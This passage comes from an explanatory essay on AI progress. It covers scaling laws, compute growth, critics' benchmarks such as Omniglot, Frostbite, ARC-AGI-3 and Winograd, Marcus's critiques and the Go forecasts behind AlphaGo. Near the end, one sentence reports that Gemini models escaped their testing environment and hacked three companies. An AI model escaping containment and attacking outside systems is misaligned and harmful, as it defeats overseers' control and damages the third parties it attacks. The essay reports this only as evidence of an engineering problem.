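| Brain, complicated synapses, 30 years | 10²⁷ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Meta's 405-billion-weight model (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ |

By 2024, training compute had exceeded the lower estimate for the brain but reached only 4% of the higher one. Neither comparison predicts what a model can do, because evolution shaped the brain before birth and brains and models learn from very different inputs.

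LeCun's date can't be graded as a forecast of human-level intelligence, because he put a question mark after it and gave reasons to doubt it. As a forecast of computing power, it was far too cautious for anyone able to buy thousands of chips. Earlier forecasters had been bolder. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that Hans Moravec and others had extrapolated the growth of computing decades before, and concluded that affordable computers would support insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. Gwern considers these forecasts accurate so far, but people remember Moravec partly because his dates worked out.

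### Scaling laws

The brain comparison could not show how much better a network would become if it were ten times larger. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, answered this by measurement. They trained many transformers of different sizes to predict the next token and found that the error fell along a smooth curve. When a network has enough data and training time, its error is approximately

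L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, not counting those that only turn tokens into vectors. L is the error from the earlier gelato example, averaged over a large amount of text.

Because the exponent is small, the error falls steadily but slowly as networks grow. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so every tenfold increase in size removes about 16% of the remaining error. The table applies the formula to a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and to two larger ones. The last column converts the error into the probability a network would give each correct token if that probability were the same for every token.

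| Weights | Predicted error | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.60 | 20% |

Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for data and training compute. The exponent for compute was only about 0.05, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much compute, the same factor as in LeCun's lecture.

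A scaling law of this kind is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. Researchers disagree about why it holds, and the curve could bend beyond the range they have measured. In 2020, it gave companies a forecast they could test before spending more. If ten small networks lie on the curve, a much larger one probably will too.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the forecast in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out at around 100 billion weights, and writes that most people were surprised when the benefits continued. GPT-3's error was about 1.7, close to what the curves for compute predicted. It was slightly higher than in the table because GPT-3 was trained on less text than a network its size could use.

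The bigger surprise was that, thanks to the lower error, GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. GPT-2 could do some tasks without special training, but researchers usually fine-tuned such models for each new task. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French for it. OpenAI had not trained it to learn from examples in this way, and its weights did not change while it did so.

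GPT-3's arithmetic shows why the formula could not have predicted this. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. After seeing some worked examples, the version with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10% of the time. The largest version got all the two-digit sums right and 80% of the three-digit ones. Prediction error had fallen gradually between the two versions, but three-digit addition had gone from almost absent to fairly reliable.

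Gwern's conclusion that AI researchers had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" goes too far, because Sutskever and Kaplan's group had both reasoned correctly about network size. But neither had forecast which abilities would appear at which size.

Gwern believed strongly in scale but also underestimated how much other people would pay for it, which was the gap in LeCun's calculation too. After GPT-3, which he estimated had cost about $5 million to train, he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Within five years companies were spending billions of dollars on a single supercomputer.

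### How training compute grew

A simple formula gives the training compute of a transformer:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens in training. For each token, the forward pass uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, which makes six operations. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³.

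Meta's 2024 model trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 116 times as many as GPT-3's. Meta used about 50 times as many tokens but only 2.3 times as many weights, so most of the increase came from data. A forecast that networks would keep growing as fast as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have been right about compute but wrong about weights.

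The change followed a correction to the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised companies to use most of any extra compute to train a larger network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. To test the finding, they trained a network of 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat DeepMind's earlier network of 280 billion weights, which had used about the same compute.

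The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Supercomputer speed grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, so faster machines explain only part of the increase. A company can also train for longer, devote more of an existing machine to one model or use each chip more efficiently. If a machine becomes 2.5 times faster and a company runs it for 1.6 times as long, compute grows fourfold.

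For this reason, 4 or 5 is the wrong growth factor to use in LeCun's calculation. He was asking how fast machines would become, and a longer training run doesn't make a machine faster. Training runs also can't keep getting longer, because at some point a competitor who starts later on better chips will finish first.

Growth in compute was also uneven. According to Gwern, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind had announced two and a half years earlier. A forecaster comparing only those two systems would have thought that growth had almost stopped.

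### How far scale can still go

By 2025, some of the people who had expected the most from scale wanted more new ideas. Sutskever said in December 2024 that pre-training as researchers knew it would end because, although computing power was still growing, there was only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

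The limit on text is fairly easy to estimate. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, 20 times as much as Meta used, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. If the number of weights grows as fast as the data, training on 20 times the data takes 400 times the compute. Compute that grows fourfold each year would reach that level in a little over four years. Companies can stretch the supply by repeating good text, adding video or having models write new examples, but it isn't clear how much these methods will help.

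Cost is the other limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the price of the leading supercomputer was roughly doubling every year and had reached about $7 billion by March 2025. Five more doublings would bring it to more than $200 billion. If companies stopped adding chips, speed would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, LeCun's original rate, instead of 2.5.

Karpathy doubts that scale would be enough even without these limits. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a reader's summary of the interview, lists abilities he thinks language models lack, such as continuing to learn after training and reflecting on what they have learned. In his view, these need new algorithms and won't come from larger models or reinforcement learning on more kinds of task.

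Supporters of scale can answer that people have made this objection before. Many researchers in 2019 would have said that learning a task from three examples required a new algorithm, but GPT-3 did it with an existing one. Besides scaling pre-training, companies now put more compute into reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering, and neither depends directly on the supply of human text.

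The two sides disagree mainly about which abilities come with a lower error. Scaling laws predict the error well, but nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from it. GPT-3's arithmetic is good evidence that a large model can acquire skills that a smaller one lacks when the training text contains examples of them. Continual learning seems different, because a model whose weights are fixed after training can't learn permanently, however many weights it has. It can keep notes and reread them later. If that is a good enough substitute, larger models could go much further than Karpathy expects.

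## Critics: what would deep learning lack?

Karpathy's list of things that language models cannot do belongs to a long tradition. Between 2016 and 2018, several psychologists and computer scientists published similar lists for the neural networks of the time and doubted that more data and bigger networks would be enough to overcome these limits.

Criticism of this kind can mean different things. "Networks cannot learn a new letter from one example" describes the present, so a later success doesn't show that it was false. "Networks will not learn a new letter from one example without being taught about pen strokes" is a forecast about the method, and a network that learned the letter without that teaching would refute it. "Deep learning is about to stall" is a forecast about the whole field. People who quote old critics, whether to mock or praise them, often replace one of these claims with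 another.

### What children bring to a new task

The most detailed list came from cognitive science. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrasted pattern recognition with model building. A pattern recogniser learns which inputs go with which labels or rewards. Someone with a model of the world can also explain what happened, imagine what would have happened in other circumstances, and plan. To learn and think like people, they argued, machines would need these ingredients:

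- Intuitive physics: infants of about two months already expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology: infants expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.
- Causal models: people explain what they see by how it came about, for example a letter by the pen strokes that made it.
- Compositionality: people build new ideas out of familiar parts.
- Learning to learn: people use their experience of earlier tasks to learn a new one faster.

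A network from Facebook learned to judge whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall, and it did as well as people on pictures of real towers. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement, while a person can also say what would happen if somebody glued two blocks together or bumped the table.

Lake and colleagues were not hostile to neural networks and did not predict that progress would stop. They also took no position on whether the ingredients are innate, built in by a designer or learned from experience. Their claim is therefore easy to defend, because a network that learned intuitive physics from videos would be consistent with it. They set two challenges to make the discussion more concrete.

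### A new letter from one example

The standard test for reading handwritten digits supplies 6,000 training pictures of each digit, and by 2012 the best ConvNets had an error rate of only 0.2%. But people can recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had therefore collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. In the main task, a person or program sees one drawing of a new character and has to pick out the same character from 20 in that alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

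They also built Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a system that uses compositionality, causality and learning to learn. BPL treats a character as a small program for moving a pen. It looks for strokes that could have produced the drawing, then calculates how well slight variations of those strokes would explain each candidate. It learns what strokes are usually like from other alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them.

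Three years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compared BPL with the neural networks that had come out since. The table gives the error on the main task. The last column is for networks that also trained on rotated copies of the characters, which count as extra characters.

| Learner | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets | Trained on 30, with rotated copies |
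|---|---|---|---|
| People (no special training) | 4.5% at most | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% to 4.3% | |
| Simple ConvNet | 13.5% | 23.2% | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Attentive comparator | | | 1.5% |

The human error rate is an upper limit because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The attentive comparator, a network that compares two drawings by alternating between them, had a lower error rate, but its training drawings were also randomly stretched, shifted and otherwise distorted.

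A prototypical network turns every drawing into a vector and picks the candidate whose vector is closest to the example's. Its designers train it on thousands of small problems of this kind, so it does learn to learn, but they give it no information about pen strokes. Its error was only 4.0% on the version of the task that most researchers used, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets and are easier to tell apart. When Lake and colleagues ran it on their original task, the error was more than three times as high.

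The column for five alphabets is probably the most informative, since most people can read only one or two. BPL did nearly as well with the smaller training set, while the prototypical network got almost a third of the answers wrong.

Researchers could therefore disagree about whether anyone had solved Omniglot. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) proposed a harder replacement because recent methods were "almost perfect". *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reported that deep learning had been unable to reach human level on the original task without heavy use of altered training pictures. Its own network reached that level by comparing the parts of two drawings and how those parts relate, which is a weak form of compositionality.

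Recognition was also only one of five tasks. BPL could draw new examples of a character so well that judges picked out the machine's drawings only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By 2019 no one had tested the same neural network on all five tasks.

Lake and colleagues had expected new models to meet the challenge with compositionality, causality and learning to learn. They were partly right about the mechanism. Learning to learn brought most of the gains in recognition, but the models relied on extra training data rather than any knowledge of how people write.

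### Frostbite

The second challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then must reach it before time runs out, while avoiding bears and catching fish for extra points. DeepMind's system for Atari games matched or beat people on 29 of 49 games, but it did badly at Frostbite because plans in that game take many steps to succeed.

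| Player | Experience of the game | Score, compared with the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Professional games tester | 2 hours | 100% |
| DeepMind's original system | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| Improved version | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| The same version | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same version | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same version, fully trained | 924 hours | 83% |
| Best version by 2016 | 924 hours | 96% |

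Random play scores about 1.5% of the professional's average of 4,335 points. Two of the paper's authors each beat that average after watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practicing for at most 20 minutes. This was an informal experiment with two motivated players, but the gap is so large that a better experiment would hardly change the conclusion.

Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest score or beating a friend by only a little. The Atari systems would have needed retraining for each goal. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to the game with years of experience and the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch.

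Later systems beat the professional's score. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 did better than the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, including Frostbite, but it used up to hundreds of times as much play as the original system. In 2021 another system, EfficientZero, needed only two hours of play on each of 26 games to reach a typical score slightly above the human one. It learned to predict the consequences of its actions and planned with those predictions, so it had a model of the game, as the critics had recommended. But it had no intuitive physics or psychology, and its score on Frostbite stayed far below the professional's.

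### Games without instructions

A language model of 2026 may have been trained on guides to Frostbite, so the game no longer tests how fast a machine can learn something new. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI for that purpose and published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first edition scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

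For years, larger networks barely raised scores. GPT-3 scored about 0% on the first edition in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that had been trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. On this test, the people who said that scale needed help from another method were right, although that method was reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which they had not listed.

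The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and is much closer to the Frostbite challenge. It consists of 135 small games with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level a model earns

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

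up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%, and with 100 actions it gets 1%. At the launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time. The formula punishes trying everything until something works, which is how the early Atari systems learned.

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | With the company's own memory features |
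|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper gave the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch as 0.37%. A revision a month later gave it as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

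In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only its written notes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to every customer and not made for the test. The second figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two numbers in the table may come from different sets of games.

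ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in which order. With the extra memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten people, but the result still surprised the organisers, who had expected before the launch that machines would keep needing more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve.

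Lake and colleagues used "causal model" to mean rules about objects and their effects, and ARC Prize considers that Astra passed this part of the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built such models into Astra. But it didn't start from scratch, because pre-training on an enormous amount of text gave it some equivalent of the experience a person brings to a new game. This fits the critics' account of what deep learning lacked better than their expectations about how to supply it.

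The games may not have been entirely new to the July and September models, since companies trained them after the format had become public and could have practised on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 recognised common game mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

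### Pronouns and common sense

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as a test of common sense. Its sentences come in pairs, like the one about the piano and the door in the section on language. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearer noun" is right half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

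In 2011 it seemed reasonable to suppose that only a system with everyday knowledge of sizes, people and motives could do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The best entry in the organisers' July 2016 contest resolved 58% of the pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) summarises the contest results as not much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first above-chance score on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups fine-tuned pre-trained transformers on pronoun problems, and the second group had paid people to write about 44,000 of these problems.

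Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two people who had written or promoted the original schemas, concluded that success on the test was no evidence of common sense. They had assumed that a system able to answer these questions would also know much more, but a system can learn one kind of question thoroughly without the rest. They also found that nobody could say precisely whether a given sentence met Levesque's conditions. For example, whether two words "often occur together" depends on which texts one counts.

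Several people had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Another researcher, Charles Ortiz, suggested requiring an explanation for each answer.

The early warnings are evidence that the paper was not moving the goalposts, even though some of the people who set the test rejected it after machines passed. However, Hofstadter expected tricks made for one narrow kind of sentence, and the systems that succeeded were general language models with a little extra training. Their successors improved on many language tests at once, so the test did reflect real progress, although it was a poor measure of common sense.

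### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus had criticised neural networks since the 1990s. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) restates much of what he wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 and lists ten problems. Three are about learning, four about structure and reasoning, and three about reliability.

The first group of criticisms is that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations and assumes a stable world. To show how people learn, Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say whether they have a schmister, but he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. Chatbots can now easily learn a new word this way. However, models are trained on more data than before, and most of their knowledge still comes from trillions of tokens of text. Transfer has improved,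 though results on the private puzzle games suggest the improvement is uneven.

As for whether deep learning needs a stable world, a model can now look up recent events, but its weights stay fixed between training runs. Forecasting is a fair test of how well models handle change. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average Brier score of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better).

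According to the second group, networks cannot handle hierarchical structure, draw open-ended inferences, use prior knowledge or tell causes from correlations. Most of these claims drew on a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. When he then tested them on odd numbers, they copied 15 as 14.

The failure comes from how backpropagation changes weights. In binary, an even number always ends in 0. The derivative for a weight includes that weight's input as a factor, as in the first section, so a weight whose input is always 0 never changes. Meanwhile, the unit for the last output digit learns to output 0 every time. A person sees at once that the rule is "copy", but nothing in the training makes the network treat the last digit like the others. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but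 cannot go beyond them.

Twenty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar weakness in RNNs, which were poor at compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts. They taught networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. If the training data contained "jump" only by itself, along with many longer commands about walking and running, the networks got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

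In 2022 Google researchers got an existing language model to score at least 99% on a test of this kind by showing it 14 examples of how to break a command into smaller ones. The next year Lake and Baroni reported that an ordinary transformer had an error rate below 1% on new combinations after training on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It still failed completely on sequences longer than any in its training. The early critics were therefore right that standard training did not reliably teach neural networks to recombine parts, though any who thought that networks could not learn to do so were wrong.

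Deep learning models have improved most on prior knowledge that people have written down. Marcus gave the example of asking whether Prince William was taller than his baby son, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Chatbots now answer them easily. Models are weaker on physical knowledge. In June 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta showed models pairs of videos, one physically possible and one showing something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most of the models did little better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

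Open-ended inference shows the same division. AI systems have reached gold-medal level in mathematics but score poorly at following a story in a video, as described in the section on five-year forecasts. The best evidence of progress on cause and effect is ARC-AGI-3, where a player can test an idea by acting on it. This is easier than finding a cause in data that someone else collected.

The last criticisms are that networks are opaque, that nobody can fully trust their answers and that they are hard to engineer with. In March 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions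 they tried.

Some of the best models still often invent answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures how often a model that cannot answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports rates of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference seems to depend more on what a company trains for than on general ability, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the two models the same overall score.

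Deep learning has perhaps improved least on the concern about engineering. OpenAI was at first puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and changing two settings multiplied it. Engadget also mentions a Wall Street Journal report of September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Engineers now have to guard against systems carrying out actions nobody asked for, as well as the failures under changed conditions that worried Marcus in 2018.

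### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Nine of Marcus's ten headings contain the words "thus far". The headings describe deep learning as it was in 2018, and most were accurate. He also made two claims about the future.

Gary Marcus argued that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence, a claim nobody can settle before such a system exists. He was more specific about unsupervised learning, which he discussed mainly as grouping similar items or predicting the next frame of a video. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference", and he placed common sense mostly outside the scope of deep learning. Both judgements proved wrong when researchers applied self-supervised learning to text on a large scale.

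Marcus's preferred remedy was to combine networks with older, symbolic AI, and he was partly right about the mechanism. Language models now write and run programs, which are symbolic. ARC Prize gave its first open-source prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small model that plays by writing Python, and several entries on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* have a model write a simulation of the game and test it against what has happened so far. However, the network writes the program in these systems, whereas Marcus had expected people to add the symbolic part to the network's design.

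Marcus's other claim was that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He quoted Chollet, who had written in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". That was plausible for those two fields, where few errors remained on the standard tests. Deep learning as a whole, however, went on to produce GPT-3, AlphaFold and reasoning models after 2018. The word "may" strictly makes the forecast too vague to grade, but most people read it as predicting that progress would slow, and that was wrong.

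Marcus sees his record differently. In March 2024 he graded his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked most of the claims "still true" and judged the article "right on the money". He conceded "immense progress" since 2022, but said that the article had been about obstacles to general intelligence.

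Some of the marks on Marcus's report card are fair. Models still made stupid errors and invented facts, and his warning that scaling laws describe prediction error, not comprehension, was sound. Other marks were easy to earn, such as the one for claiming that AI is full of hype. At least one was generous, since Marcus wrote that driverless cars had still seen no commercial rollout, but Waymo had carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023. The report card also contains few statements that could have turned out false by 2024, so its many "still true" marks are weak evidence of his ability to forecast.

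Other researchers attacked the 2018 paper as soon as it came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, complained that Marcus barely mentioned successes such as machine translation and played down ImageNet. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, was more sympathetic and thought sudden success might have "intoxicated" researchers and drawn them towards easy applications. After the 2022 article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mocked Marcus on Twitter.

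The most useful reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander in June 2022. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and Alexander showed that GPT-3 answered most of them correctly. Marcus then had new questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and Alexander predicted that the next models would answer those too. Marcus objected that fixing particular mistakes is not the same as understanding. Alexander's prediction held up well for the kinds of question they were arguing about, but that doesn't show that models will ever stop making new mistakes.

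Much the same argument recurred in June 2025. Researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, and found that accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew. Marcus took this as support for what he had said since 1998, that networks fail outside the range of their training. Critics answered that ten discs already take 1,023 moves, that a model has limited room to write them down, and that the same models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs. The program is enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but Marcus could fairly answer that it works by manipulating symbols.

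## Go and radiology: two dated forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Marcus and the other critics rarely gave dates, but forecasters did for two tasks, playing the board game Go and reading medical scans. In 2014, people who followed computer Go thought a program would need about ten years to beat the best players, but it took less than two. In 2016, Hinton expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and the United States now has more radiologists than it had then.

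### "Maybe ten years"

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) puts the number of possible move sequences at about 35⁸⁰ for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go, or roughly 10¹²³ and 10³⁶⁰. No computer can search either game completely. A chess program can judge a position roughly by counting the pieces, but Go has no comparable shortcut.

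Go programs were therefore weak for decades. In 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, an explainer on the speed of AI progress. Programs improved quickly after 2006, when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting its wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto suggested in *Go-bot, go* (July 2014) that randomness might finally allow machines to master the game.

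Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat a professional that spring with a four-stone head start. A Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had reached 6 dan (a dan is a grade of skill), the level of a very strong amateur, by 2012 and had been gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

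In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted that a machine could reach world-champion level in Go within ten years. The Wired article mentioned his forecast as a warning against such predictions, but Hsu was right about the date. He wrongly expected the machine to succeed by searching enormous numbers of positions, as Deep Blue had done.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

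Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced DeepMind's program on 27 January 2016. It combined tree search with two kinds of neural network:

1. DeepMind trained a 13-layer ConvNet, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from games that strong players had played online. The network learned to predict the human player's next move and got 57% right.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. It learned by the same rule that Mnih and colleagues used for glimpses, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
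3. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself. From one position in each game, a second ConvNet, the value network, learned to predict the winner. Using many positions from the same game would have encouraged it to memorise the result, because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone.
4. During a match, AlphaGo used the policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to judge the positions they led to. It averaged each judgement with the result of one fast simulated game.

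At each step of the search, AlphaGo examined the move with the highest value of

Q + P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the policy network gives to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it so far, and Q is the average judgement from those tries, between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). (The full formula multiplies the second term by a factor that grows slowly during the search.) Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3.

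| Tries so far | Score of A | Score of B | Move examined next | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.40 | 0.30 | A | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.6/3 = 0.20 | 0.30 | B | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45 | B | |

A looked better at first, but after two mediocre results the search shifted to B. After thousands of tries, AlphaGo played the move it had examined most often. Since the networks ruled out most moves immediately, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match.

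In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It also won three of five informal games with less time per move. No program had previously beaten a professional without a head start. Lee Se-dol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 in March 2016 but lost 4–1. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, almost half a century earlier.

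### Was the result foreseeable?

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui that many experts had not expected a machine to master Go within a decade. In February 2016 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that experts had agreed on this. He knew of no systematic survey, and he had found several people who expected a program to succeed sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, had extended the trend in their strength, which put success four years away. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the team that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that Go would take five years at most.

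| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When a program would beat the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | Right |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | One year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 | Right |

The table is a small sample of forecasts that people happened to remember, so it can't show what most experts believed. It does show that the trend alone was a poor guide, because Yamashita and Bostrom extended the same kind of curve, three years apart, and their predicted dates differ by nine years.

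The better clue came from ConvNets. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh reported a network that predicted 44% of expert moves. Ten days later, Chris Maddison and colleagues, including Sutskever and two future designers of AlphaGo, reported 55%. Their network played about as well as a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move, even though it chose its moves without looking ahead. Combining such a network with Monte Carlo search was an obvious next step, but nobody had yet published a strong program that did so. In November 2015 Facebook researchers described one that reached 5 dan on the internet server where DeepMind had collected its training games.

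On 6 January 2015, Brundage predicted on Twitter that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go in 2015 or 2016, based on Maddison and colleagues' result. Coulom and Bostrom had less evidence because they gave their dates before these papers came out.

Hardware also made a large difference. The next table uses Elo ratings that DeepMind published in *Nature*. A player rated d points above an opponent should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games.

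| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 1 graphics chip | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 processors, 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | | 2,908 |
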